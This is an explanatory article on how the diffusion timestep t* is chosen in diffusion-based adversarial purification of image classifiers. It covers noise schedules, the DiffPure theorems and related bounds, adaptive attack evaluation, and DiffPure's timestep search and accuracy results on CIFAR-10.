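# Choosing the diffusion timestep in adversarial purification

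## How noising and denoising removes an attack, and what the timestep controls

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "lorry". Someone who knows how the network works can make it return a wrong label by changing the picture's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the change an adversarial perturbation. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports that a standard package of attacks reduced the accuracy of ordinary classifiers to 0% on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel thumbnails in ten classes, and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes.

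The best-known defence, adversarial training, feeds attacked pictures to the classifier while it learns. It works fairly well against the kind of attack used in training but much worse against others. Adversarial purification leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a separate generative model to clean each picture before the classifier labels it. The defender need not retrain the classifier or know the attack in advance, an advantage that *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization* (Zhang, Luo and Zhang, 2023) stresses.

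Most recent purifiers use diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove Gaussian noise (random, bell-curve-distributed changes to every pixel) from pictures. These models are best known for generating images from pure noise. A purifier instead starts from the suspect picture, adds a limited amount of noise, and uses the model to remove it. The diffusion timestep, written t*, sets how much noise the purifier adds. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, describe the noise as diluting the perturbation. Too little noise lets the perturbation through to the classifier, while too much also destroys the picture's content.

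### The attacker's budget

A test of a defence has to limit how much the attacker may change an image. An ℓ∞ budget caps the change to any single pixel value. An ℓ2 budget caps the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values. By convention, both use pixel values from 0 to 1. The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and on ImageNet it is 4/255. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

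These budgets differ in size as well as shape. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so changing every value by 8/255 produces a change of ℓ2 length (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by only about 2.3/255, although the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels. The threat model specifies both the kind and the size of the attack. Some threat models use neither ℓ∞ nor ℓ2 distance. StAdv, for instance, moves pixels slightly within the image and mostly preserves their brightness.

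### Adding the noise

The forward process is the gradual mixing of a picture x with noise. Nobody has to simulate it step by step, because one formula jumps straight to the chosen timestep:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · noise

The noise is drawn independently from a standard Gaussian for each pixel value. As t* increases from 0 to 1, α falls from 1, which leaves the image unchanged, to almost 0, which leaves almost nothing but noise.

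How fast α falls depends on the schedule β(t), the rate at which noise enters, through α(t) = exp(−∫β), with the integral running from 0 to t. In the usual linear schedule β climbs from 0.1 to 20, that is, β(s) = 0.1 + 19.9s. The integral is then 0.1t + 9.95t², which gives

α(t) = exp(−0.1t − 9.95t²).

Many papers instead count timesteps out of 1,000. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) uses a per-step noise rate that rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. This is the same schedule divided into discrete steps, so Lee and Kim's 100 steps are the same setting as Nie and colleagues' t* = 0.1.

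Timesteps are awkward to compare with an attack budget, because the picture shrinks at the same time as the noise grows. Dividing the formula through by √α takes care of that. It becomes x + σ · noise, the form in which Zhang and colleagues write the noising, with

σ = √((1 − α)/α).

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise relative to the full-strength picture. For t* = 0.1 the integral is 0.01 + 0.0995 = 0.1095, so α = 0.896 and σ = √(0.104/0.896) = 0.34. These diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the attacker's, so a perturbation of 8/255 becomes 16/255, or 0.063.

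| t* | Steps of 1,000 | Share of picture left, √α | Noise added, √(1−α) | σ | σ divided by 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 4.1 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 5.4 |
| 0.15 | 150 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 8.3 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 11.5 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 19.7 |

Lee and Kim report the added variance, 1 − α, as 0.012 at 30 steps and 0.606 at 300. The formula gives 0.012 and 0.604, and the small difference comes from dividing the schedule into discrete steps. σ is about 3.5 times t* up to t* = 0.2 and increases faster beyond that.

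The last column compares the noise and the attack pixel by pixel, so it overstates how well the noise hides the attack, even at the smallest timesteps. The attacker coordinates all 3,072 values to push in a single direction, while random noise spreads over every direction and has a standard deviation of only σ along any one of them. At t* = 0.1, σ is 0.34, while the attack's full length can reach 0.063 × √3,072, or about 3.5. The strongest perturbation within the budget is therefore still ten times the size of the noise along its own direction, so the denoiser must remove most of it.

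### Taking the noise away

The reverse process runs the schedule backwards from t* to 0. At each step the network receives the current noisy picture and the step number, and it estimates the noise in the picture. The update, with t counted in steps and α taken at step t, is

x(t−1) = [x(t) − β(t)/√(1−α(t)) · predicted noise] / √(1−β(t)) + s(t) · fresh noise

Each reverse step subtracts a small fraction of the predicted noise, scales the picture up slightly to undo the fading, and adds a little fresh noise of size s(t). The fresh noise keeps the picture at the noise level used to train the network for that step. This is the DDPM sampler. A variant called DDIM leaves out the fresh noise, so the whole path is fixed once the forward noise is drawn.

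The predicted noise, multiplied by −1/√(1−α), estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noised pictures. The score points in the direction that increases a noisy picture's log-density fastest, and its length, the score norm, is the rate of that increase. The reverse process follows this direction, removing noise and making the picture more plausible. Natural pictures don't contain perturbations tuned against one classifier, so the process tends to remove them.

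In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that purifying attacked CIFAR-10 pictures with DDPM left them further from their clean originals than the attack had. The ℓ2 distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. An index of visual similarity, on which identical pictures score 1, fell from 0.97 to 0.80. Nie and colleagues, by contrast, observed that purified faces "match the clean images".

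A different effect, which Liu and Wei call compression, seems to protect the classifier. They kept the noise draws fixed and sent many slightly altered versions of one picture through the purifier, which shrank the cloud of versions from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. An adversarial perturbation is one such slight alteration, so it shrinks too. Compression was stronger at larger timesteps. With DDPM, a small random change kept 55% of its length at 10 steps, 30% at 50 and 23% at 100. A purifier that only denoises compressed slightly more at every timestep they tried, which is consistent with the denoiser doing most of the removal.

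### One picture at three timesteps

Suppose an attacker has altered a CIFAR-10 thumbnail of a cat, within the 8/255 budget, so that the classifier returns "dog".

At t* = 0.01, or 10 steps, σ is about 0.045, which is less than the perturbation at a single pixel. The noised thumbnail looks the same, and the denoiser has little noise to remove. More than half of the attacker's change may well survive, and the classifier probably still answers "dog". Liu and Wei found that a purifier at this setting classified only 0.1% of pictures correctly when the attacker knew its noise draws.

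At t* = 0.1 the thumbnail is visibly grainy. The noise hides the fur and whiskers, but the ears, outline and colours remain. The denoiser keeps the outline and generates new fur, which may differ from the original. The attacker's change also consisted of faint local detail, so much of it disappears too, and the classifier now has a good chance of labelling the image "cat". Under the same demanding test, 23.7% of pictures were classified correctly with Liu and Wei's purifier at 100 steps.

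At t* = 0.3 the thumbnail has 63% of its contrast left, under noise with a standard deviation of 0.78 on a scale from −1 to 1. A viewer would see a brown smudge on green. The denoiser is trained to produce sharp pictures, so it still returns one that fits the smudge, but that picture could just as easily show a dog or a frog as the cat. Nguyen and colleagues call this purification error. They illustrate it with a toy distribution that has two peaks, at 1 and −1, where a sample that starts at the peak at 1 can follow the reverse path to the wrong peak. This can happen without an attack, so a large t* puts every picture at risk, including the great majority that nobody has tampered with.

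The numbers in this example are for thumbnails. Nie and colleagues noised high-resolution photographs of faces to t* = 0.3, against an attack twice as large, and the faces were still recognisable after denoising. A larger picture has many more pixels covering each feature, so more of the feature probably remains visible at the same σ. A timestep that suits one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the right timestep for another.

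### How researchers test a purifier

Two percentages describe each setting of t*. Standard accuracy is the share of unattacked pictures that the classifier labels correctly after purification, so it shows how much the defence harms performance when there is no attack. Robust accuracy is the share that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker has perturbed the pictures within the budget. A published robust accuracy is best read as an upper limit, because it is measured against a particular attack and a better one can lower it.

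For that reason, the choice of attack matters as much as the choice of timestep. An attack crafted against the bare classifier achieves almost nothing against the purified system, as Nie and colleagues confirmed for their own defence. A serious test uses an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the full defence, including the purifier and its weights, but usually not the random draws it will make.

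The most commonly used attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how the classifier's error changes with each pixel value, moves every value one small step in the direction that increases the error, clips the total change back inside the budget, and repeats. Against a purifier, the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, and the memory this takes grows with the number of steps, so attackers have used shortcuts. BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) runs the purifier as normal but substitutes a simple function for it when computing gradients, typically one that returns its input unchanged. Poor gradients weaken the attack, and Lee and Kim showed that several purifiers owed much of their reported robustness to this. If the purifier itself runs an optimisation on each picture, as Zhang and colleagues' does, the attacker has to differentiate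 through that as well, and *TARO* (2026) explains this requirement in detail.

Randomness is the other difficulty, because a purifier draws new noise each time and a gradient computed for one draw may point the wrong way for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several draws before each step. Lee and Kim's version of the combined attack, PGD+EOT, takes 200 steps with 20 draws at each. AutoAttack is a package of attacks that many researchers use to compare defences of all kinds. Its standard version contains four attacks, including Square, which uses no gradients, and its second version is for randomised defences. Nie and colleagues ran both versions and reported the lower accuracy. Lee and Kim found PGD+EOT stronger than AutoAttack against diffusion purifiers and recommend it.

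Stopping an attack too soon can also make a purifier look more robust than it is. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests on pictures of web pages, continuing an adaptive attack to 180 steps lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 points and another's by 2.5. That check covered only 20 pages, and the interval around the 15-point drop runs from 2.5 to 30.

Liu and Wei argue that EOT does not handle the randomness properly. The attacker optimises against an average over many noise draws, but the defender purifies the image with one particular draw, and the direction found with EOT had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best direction for that draw. On CIFAR-10 at 100 steps, their purifier kept 59.3% robust accuracy under PGD+EOT and 23.7% when the attacker used the same draws as the defender. They regard the extra robustness under PGD+EOT as an illusion caused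 by poor gradients. A defender could fairly reply that a real attacker does not know the draws, and that unpredictability is a legitimate part of the defence. That reply holds only as long as the draws stay secret and the attacker cannot keep submitting images until one gets through. Results from the two kinds of test should not be compared directly.

Lee and Kim estimate that a single experiment, with 30 passes through the network for each gradient, takes almost ten days on one high-end graphics processor. Most studies have therefore followed Nie and colleagues in measuring robust accuracy on a fixed random subset of 512 test pictures. With that sample size, the standard error for an accuracy near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5/512), or 2.2 points, so the usual 95% interval extends more than 4 points either way. The "±" figures in Lee and Kim's tables give the spread over five runs, which reflects the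 randomness of the attack and the defence but not the choice of pictures.

Nie and colleagues checked their subset by comparing the accuracy of 25 published defences on it with their accuracy on the whole test set. Sixteen came within 1.5 points. The largest gap was 3 points (56.17% on the full set, 59.18% on the subset). On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ attack, ten of the eleven defences scored higher on the subset, which suggests that it is slightly easier than the full set. The ranking of the defences mostly held, since they were all tested on the same pictures and share much of the error. But some error still affects comparisons. If two settings of t* give different outcomes on 15% of the pictures, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a gain of a point or two on 512 pictures is weak grounds for preferring one timestep to another.

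## What theory says about how much noise to add

Nie and colleagues proved two theorems about the timestep t* when they proposed their purifier, DiffPure. The first gives a reason to add more noise and the second a reason to add less. Even together, they do not determine t*, so researchers still have to find it by experiment. A much simpler example in the paper's appendix explains the trade-off better than either theorem.

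### Clean and attacked pictures become harder to tell apart

In Theorem 3.1, Nie and colleagues compare the distributions of clean and attacked images, p_t and q_t, at timestep t of the forward process. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is the average of log(p_t/q_t) over images drawn from p_t. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as it becomes easier to tell which one an image came from. Nie and colleagues prove that this divergence falls as t increases, unless the distributions already coincide.

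The proof starts from the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability density changes under a steady drift combined with random noise. The fading of the picture treats both populations alike and can be undone exactly, so it leaves the divergence where it was. Only the noise changes it, and differentiating gives

d/dt KL(p_t‖q_t) = −½ β(t) · F(p_t‖q_t).

F is the Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between the scores of the two distributions. An average of squares is never negative and β is positive, so the KL divergence never increases. This assumes that both densities are smooth and decay quickly in the tails, which is a mild condition.

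Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2024) prove the same result in *LoRID* for a forward process with discrete steps. Both populations follow the same noising rule, so the divergence between them at step t equals the divergence at step t+1 plus a second term. That term measures how much the populations differ in which pictures at step t are likely to have led to a given noisier picture at step t+1. It cannot be negative, so the divergence never rises from one step to the next.

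Neither proof gives a useful rate. How fast the divergence falls depends on F, which depends on the distribution of attacked pictures at every noise level. That distribution changes with the attack and has no known formula. Nie and colleagues conclude that, for any chosen threshold, there is a smallest timestep that brings the divergence below it, but they do not calculate that timestep or say what threshold would be low enough.

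A crude bound can be calculated for a single picture and its attacked copy. After noising, they are two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and centres ‖a‖ apart, where a is the perturbation, so the KL divergence between them is ‖a‖²/(2σ²). For a full-strength ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, that is 3.48²/(2 × 0.116), or about 52. By Pinsker's inequality, the attack can then change the probability of a correct answer by at most √(KL/2). Here that bound is about 5, which is uninformative because a probability cannot change by more than 1. Lowering the bound to 10 percentage points requires a divergence of 0.02, which means σ of about 17 and t* of about 0.75, where only 6% of the picture's contrast remains.

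Another problem, which no rate would fix, is that a distribution of images does not include labels. Suppose an attacker could turn every cat into an ordinary-looking dog and every dog into an ordinary-looking cat, in equal numbers. The clean and attacked populations would be identical and the divergence between them zero, yet the classifier would get every attacked image wrong. The divergence is also practically zero at t = 1, because both populations are pure noise.

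Liu and Wei looked for the connection in practice using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common measure of how far apart two collections of images are. Purification brought the attacked collection closer to the clean one, as expected from the theorem. But across several purifiers and timesteps, a smaller distance did not consistently go with higher robust accuracy.

### A distance bound that is smallest with no noise

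Theorem 3.2 concerns one picture at a time. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖purified − clean‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · C_s.

Here γ is half the integral of β from 0 to t*. Since α = exp(−∫β), the quantity e^(2γ) is 1/α, and the square root is simply the noise level σ. C depends on the number of pixel values d:

C = √(2d + 4√(d·log(1/δ)) + 4·log(1/δ)).

The first term of the bound is the full length of the attack. The second covers the noise that the forward process adds and the noise that the reverse process adds, and C is a length that the two together rarely exceed. The third is the furthest the denoiser's score could move the image. C_s is twice the score's maximum length, which the theorem assumes is finite.

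On CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, with δ = 0.05, C is 80.9 and the noise term is 27.5. The attack term is at most 3.5, about an eighth of that. The score term can only be estimated, because C_s is assumed rather than measured. A network that predicts nearly all of the noise has a score of length about √3072/0.32, or 172, at this timestep, and a longer one at earlier timesteps, so C_s is at least 344 and the score term is at least 19. The whole bound is then about 50, while the greatest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 images, one all black and one all white, is 111.

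The movements behind the second and third terms largely cancel, because the reverse process uses the score to remove the noise. The bound is this loose because the proof separates them with the triangle inequality and adds their lengths as if they pointed the same way. The DDPM-purified images that Liu and Wei measured were only about 7.3 from their originals on the −1 to 1 scale used here.

Both γ and σ grow with t*, so the bound grows too. It is smallest at t* = 0, where it equals ‖a‖ and the purifier does nothing, so choosing t* to minimise the bound would disable the defence. *Diffusion Models Demand Contrastive Guidance for Adversarial Purification to Advance* (Bai, Huang et al., 2024) points out that the bound is larger than the attack itself for any t* > 0.

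Liu and Wei also found that DDIM and a purifier that only denoises moved attacked pictures further from their originals, just as DDPM did. The largest change to any single pixel value rose from 0.031, the attacker's limit, to between 0.24 and 0.32. Classifiers still do much better on the purified pictures, so closeness to the clean original is a poor target for setting t*.

Nie and colleagues infer from the two theorems that there is a "sweet spot" at a fairly small t*, since most attacks are small. This is sensible, but one theorem is about the divergence between populations and the other is about the distance between two pictures, so they don't show how much added distance is acceptable for a given drop in divergence. Nie and colleagues found the value of t* by a grid search, which the next section describes.

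### The trade-off in a single formula

The more helpful piece of theory is an example that Nie and colleagues built for another purpose. They wanted to check that their method of computing attack gradients gave correct answers, and for that they needed a case with a known solution. They took data consisting of one number that follows a bell curve with mean μ0 and variance σ0². The score then has an exact formula, and so does the result of the reverse process. Given a noised value x(t*), the purified value is on average

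[(1 − α) · μ0 + σ0²√α · x(t*)] / (1 − α + σ0²α).

This is a compromise between the typical value μ0 and the noisy observation. The more noise, the more weight the typical value gets.

The same example answers a question about timesteps. The forward process multiplies everything by √α, so a perturbation of size a enters the formula as √α · a. It comes out, on average, as a multiplied by

surviving share = σ0²α / (1 − α + σ0²α) = σ0² / (σ0² + σ²).

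Dividing through by α gives the second version. The fraction of the perturbation that survives depends only on the ratio of the data's variance to the noise's variance, and half survives when the variances are equal.

| t* | Data variance 0.01 | Data variance 0.1 | Data variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | 77% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 46% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 16% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 6% | 40% |

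The picture's own detail, meaning its difference from the average picture, shrinks by the same factor, because the noised value doesn't show which part came from the camera and which from the attacker. The reverse process replaces the lost detail with new random detail of variance σ0²(1 − share²), so the purified values are spread as widely as real ones. In the earlier example of the cat, this new detail is the fur that the denoiser generates.

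If the attack only shifts the mean of the Gaussian, the KL divergence in Theorem 3.1 also shrinks by this factor between t = 0 and t*. The divergence therefore has a known rate of decrease in this case, and the image loses detail at the same rate.

Within a single direction, meaning one pattern of change across all the pixels, no timestep removes the attack and keeps the content. Purification works because natural pictures vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Suppose the class depends on a feature with variance 1, while the attacker's change lies in a direction with variance 0.01. At t* = 0.1, the purifier keeps 90% of the feature and 8% of the attack. Raising t* to 0.3 removes most of the remaining attack, but also more than half of the feature. Lowering it to 0.05 keeps 97% of the feature, but leaves a quarter of the attack.

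If an attacker makes the change along the high-variance direction, 90% of it survives purification at t* = 0.1, and any timestep that erased it would erase the feature too. Liu and Wei's analysis of simple Gaussian models and trained diffusion models similarly finds that purifiers shrink changes that lead away from the set of natural-looking pictures and mostly preserve changes that stay within it.

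Their compression figures allow a rough test of the formula. A single data variance of about 0.035 reproduces the 23% of a small change that survived at 100 steps, but it predicts that 53% survives at 50 steps and about 95% at 10, far more than the 30% and 55% they measured. Real purifiers therefore remove much of the change within the first 10 steps, and then the removal levels off. This is expected if a random change is spread over many directions, most with tiny data variance and a few with large variance. The formula probably describes each direction reasonably well, but no single variance describes a whole picture.

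### What the Gaussian example leaves out

The Gaussian example has only one peak, so it cannot show noise moving a value to the wrong class. The example of Nguyen and colleagues can, because it has two peaks, at 1 and −1. If the peaks are narrow and the denoiser is perfect, the chance that a value starting at 1 comes back at −1 is 0.25% at t* = 0.1, 4% at 0.15, 12% at 0.2 and 29% at 0.3. This risk is negligible at first and then climbs fast, whereas the surviving share in the Gaussian example declines gradually over the same range. Real classes are not two points on a line, so only the shape of the curve carries over, but it suggests that standard accuracy could hold up well for a while as t* increases and then drop quickly.

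The surviving share also leaves out randomness, because it is an average over the noise draws. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* that most of the protection comes from the unpredictability of the draws.

Their main experiment compares a DDPM purifier with a DDIM purifier, which adds no fresh noise in the reverse process, against an attacker who can see the forward noise. If forward noising were the main defence, both purifiers should lose similar amounts of robustness. The DDIM purifier lost almost all of its robustness, while the DDPM purifier kept a significant part of its own until the attacker could also see the reverse-process noise.

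Theorem 3.1 is consistent with this result because it assumes that the noise is unknown, which is why the divergence falls. If an attacker knows the noise draw, the forward process only rescales the image and adds a fixed pattern, and the attacker can reverse both. Any remaining protection must come from the denoiser shrinking the perturbation, which the surviving share describes.

Liu and Wei found that the variance of a purified picture across noise draws was about 170 times its variance across input changes within an attacker's reach. In tests by Liu and colleagues, averaging over 10 draws instead of using one lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 69.04% to 55.96%. A timestep can therefore raise measured robustness either by removing more of the attack or by making the output harder to predict, and neither theorem distinguishes between these effects.

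### An error that even a perfect denoiser makes

Zollicoffer and colleagues use information theory to analyze the upper limit on t*. They treat the image as a message and the forward process as the noisy channel that carries it, with a signal-to-noise ratio of α/(1 − α), or 1/σ². The minimum mean-square error (MMSE) is the smallest average squared error that any method of recovering the image can achieve. It grows as the signal-to-noise ratio falls, so it grows with t*.

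Their Theorem 2 shows that the expected distance between purified and clean images is at least MMSE − ‖a‖. This holds for any denoiser, and they believe it is the first such lower bound for diffusion purifiers. Theorem 3 assumes that the network's error exceeds the best possible error by at most g(t), and shows that the expected distance is then at most MMSE + g(t) + ‖a‖. For an unattacked image, the error therefore lies between MMSE and MMSE + g(t). Better training can reduce g(t) but not the MMSE.

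For Gaussian data with variance 1, the MMSE is 1/(1 + SNR), where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. This simplifies to 1 − α, which is 0.10 at t* = 0.1, 0.34 at 0.2 and 0.60 at 0.3. These values equal the shares of missing detail implied by the last column of the table above, so the two approaches agree.

The theorems are more useful for showing a general direction than for calculating specific numbers. The MMSE formula that Zollicoffer and colleagues print holds only for a signal with two equally likely values, 1 and −1. Half of this MMSE is the wrong-peak risk calculated earlier. They acknowledge in an appendix that the true function depends on the data, and nobody knows it for photographs. The proofs also treat an expected distance as equal to a mean squared distance, though the two are different. The printed function never exceeds 1, while an ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 can have a length of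 3.5, so the lower limit is negative against a full-strength attack and rules nothing out.

The gap g(t) is not small either, even for a perfectly trained model. A diffusion sampler returns one plausible picture at random, but the average of all plausible pictures is the estimate that minimizes the mean squared error. A perfect sampler's squared error on a clean picture is therefore exactly twice the minimum mean squared error (MMSE).

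These objections leave only the claim that some damage to clean images is unavoidable and increases with t*. Zollicoffer and colleagues use this claim to argue for adding a little noise several times instead of a lot at once, and a later section tests that idea.

### A derived ceiling on the timestep

Bai and colleagues come closest to deriving a noise level. Their model has two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Each picture is yμ, where μ is a fixed pattern, plus standard Gaussian noise in every pixel. The classifier is linear, and its weights are the average of n training pictures, each multiplied by its label. The classifier therefore absorbs some of the noise in those pictures, and the attack pushes against that noise. The denoiser knows the exact score. Time is on a different scale from the usual one, with the picture multiplied by e^(−t) at time t.

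Under these assumptions their Theorem 3.4 requires

t* ≤ log( ‖μ‖ / (20·√(2·log(8n/δ))) ),

where δ is again the probability of failure. The limit comes from a comparison inside the proof. After noising, the part of the picture that lies along μ has to remain at least five times as large as the random part, so that its sign still gives the right class. A stronger class pattern tolerates more noise, though only logarithmically.

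This bound is limited as guidance on t* because it sets a maximum but no minimum. It doesn't include the size of the attack, and t* = 0 satisfies it, although another result in the same paper shows that the attack makes the classifier wrong when there is no purification. The theorem's printed conclusion is also an upper limit on how strongly the purified picture points towards the correct class. The label is right only if that strength is above zero, which an upper limit cannot show. The proof does establish that the sign is right at t*, before the denoising starts. The reverse equation the paper analyses also halves the score term while keeping the fresh noise, which matches neither of the two standard forms that Nie and colleagues give.

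The theorem's conditions are also far from those of ordinary images. With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, ‖μ‖ has to be at least 176, and the theorem then applies only to images with about 218 million pixel values or more, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. At that smallest ‖μ‖, the ceiling is log 2, or 0.69, the point at which the image has faded to half its contrast. On the usual linear schedule this is t* ≈ 0.37, well above any setting that Bai and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. They used 0.1 for ℓ∞ attacks, 0.075 for ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, and 0.125 for a test against unseen kinds of attack, and they list the same three timesteps for DiffPure.

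## A single timestep found by search: DiffPure on CIFAR-10

The accuracy figures in this section date from 2022, and the attack used to measure them later turned out to be too weak. Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure at t* = 0.1 and found a robust accuracy of 74.38% when they computed the attacker's gradients with Nie and colleagues' method, and 46.84% with a better method. Some later papers still use the 2022 timesteps. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) keeps them as its settings for DiffPure, and *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) also uses 100 steps on CIFAR-10.

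### How the search worked

Nie and colleagues put an unmodified diffusion model, which other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10, in front of WideResNet-28-10, a common image classifier. They measured standard and robust accuracy at a series of timesteps under three threat models: ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, ℓ2 with ε = 0.5, and StAdv with ε = 0.05. The timestep axis of their graph is labeled from 0.06 to 0.18, which corresponds to a noise level σ between 0.21 and 0.64. Every timestep they report for CIFAR-10 is a multiple of 0.025, so the grid was probably coarse, and where they report a best timestep of 0.1, the true best could just as well be 0.09 or 0.11.

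The reverse process ran in fixed steps of 0.001, so purifying one image at t* = 0.1 took 100 passes through the network. Nie and colleagues found that steps ten times smaller barely changed robust accuracy.

Ordinary backpropagation through 100 passes needs too much memory, so Nie and colleagues computed the attacker's gradients with the adjoint method. It starts from the purified picture and the gradient at that picture, then solves a second equation from t = 0 to t*. This equation retraces the reverse process and updates the gradient along the way, so the attacker stores no intermediate steps and memory use stays constant however large t* is.

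The gradient is only as accurate as the numerical solver's reconstruction of the path. Nie and colleagues checked the method on the one-number Gaussian example from the previous section, where the error shrank steadily as the steps became finer. That is much easier than computing the gradient for an image with 3,072 values, where a neural network only estimates the score. Lee and Kim blame the solver for the weak attack.

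For each threat model, Nie and colleagues also looked for the number of noise draws the attacker needs to average over. Robust accuracy stopped falling at 5 draws for ℓ∞ and at 20 for StAdv, and the number made no visible difference for ℓ2. They used 20 throughout. In their published code, they recommend three random seeds for the error bars. They measured standard accuracy on all 10,000 test images, so its sampling error is a fraction of a percentage point, much less than for the robust accuracies on the 512-image subset.

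### Rising and falling accuracy

Standard accuracy fell with every increase in t*. Robust accuracy rose and then fell for all three threat models, as expected from the trade-off between removing the attack and keeping the content. The timestep at which it peaked varied by attack but was always small. Nie and colleagues ran their main comparisons at the timestep chosen for each attack.

| Threat model | t* | σ | Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
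|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.1 | 0.34 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02 ± 0.21 | 70.64 ± 0.39 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.1 | 0.34 | WideResNet-70-16 | 90.07 ± 0.97 | 71.29 ± 0.55 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.26 | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.03 ± 0.35 | 78.58 ± 0.40 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.26 | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.68 ± 0.56 | 80.60 ± 0.57 |

The DiffPure paper ran the sweep with the smaller classifier only and reused the resulting timesteps for the larger one. With the larger classifier, robust accuracy rose by less than a percentage point against ℓ∞ attacks and by two points against ℓ2 attacks, so reusing the timesteps at least did not hurt its performance.

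In 2022, the best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 without extra training data had 65.24% robust accuracy against the ℓ∞ attack on the same images, more than 5 points below DiffPure. Against the ℓ2 attack, the best such classifier reached 78.32%, about the same as DiffPure.

The ℓ∞ budget allows a change about 3.5 times as long as the ℓ2 budget does (1.74 against 0.5), but the search chose a σ only a third larger. Raising t* lowers accuracy on every picture, so the best setting for a large attack leaves more of it in place. In the Gaussian example, along a direction where the data's variance is 0.01, 8% of the perturbation survives at the ℓ∞ setting of t* = 0.1 and 13% at the ℓ2 setting of 0.075. If both attacks spent their whole length in that direction, about twice as much of the ℓ∞ attack would get through, even with the heavier noise. Robust accuracy is also lower against ℓ∞ attacks.

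### Which timestep goes with which attack

In discussing the sweep, Nie and colleagues give the best timesteps as 0.075 for ℓ∞, 0.1 for ℓ2 and 0.15 for StAdv. Their results tables contradict this by using 0.1 for ℓ∞ and 0.075 for ℓ2.

The tables are almost certainly right. In the next sentence, Nie and colleagues reason that stronger perturbations need a larger timestep and conclude that StAdv perturbs the images most and ℓ2 least, which follows only if ℓ2 has the smallest of the three timesteps. They also tested both settings against an ℓ∞ attack, and 0.1 gave the higher robust accuracy. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* agrees with the tables, giving 100 steps for ℓ∞ and 75 for ℓ2. The conference version of the DiffPure paper still has the two values swapped in the text, so a reader who uses them will add too little noise against ℓ∞ and too much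 against ℓ2.

### What a larger timestep buys

Nie and colleagues print CIFAR-10 accuracies for two fixed timesteps against the same attack only once, in their comparison of 0.075 with 0.1 under an ℓ∞ BPDA+EOT attack.

| t* | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (BPDA+EOT) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 91.03 ± 0.35 | 77.43 ± 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 89.02 ± 0.21 | 81.40 ± 0.16 |

Increasing the timestep to 0.1 gains 4 points of accuracy on attacked images and loses 2 on clean ones. If all mistakes are equally bad, the larger timestep is better only when more than about a third of images are attacked, since 2.01/(2.01 + 3.97) = 0.34. If a mistake on an attacked image is ten times as bad as one on a clean image, the threshold drops to about 5%.

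Nie and colleagues chose the t* with the highest robust accuracy, which amounts to assuming that every input is an attack. This is the usual convention in robustness research and makes defences easy to compare, but it is a poor guide for someone whose classifier is rarely attacked, who should probably prefer a lower timestep. Nie and colleagues mention that lowering t* recovers some standard accuracy with a small loss of robustness.

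BPDA+EOT was not the strongest attack they ran. They reported several others at the same two settings, all with WideResNet-28-10.

| Attack | ℓ∞ 8/255, t* = 0.1 | ℓ2 0.5, t* = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack aimed at the bare classifier | 89.58 | 90.37 |
| Square (no gradients) | 85.42 | 88.02 |
| APGD aimed at the diffusion model only | 85.04 | 90.82 |
| BPDA+EOT | 81.40 | not reported |
| APGD aimed at the whole system | 75.91 | 84.83 |
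| AutoAttack aimed at the whole system | 70.64 | 78.58 |

APGD is a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. When Nie and colleagues used it to attack only the diffusion model, they tried to make the purified image differ as much as possible from the input and ignored the classifier.

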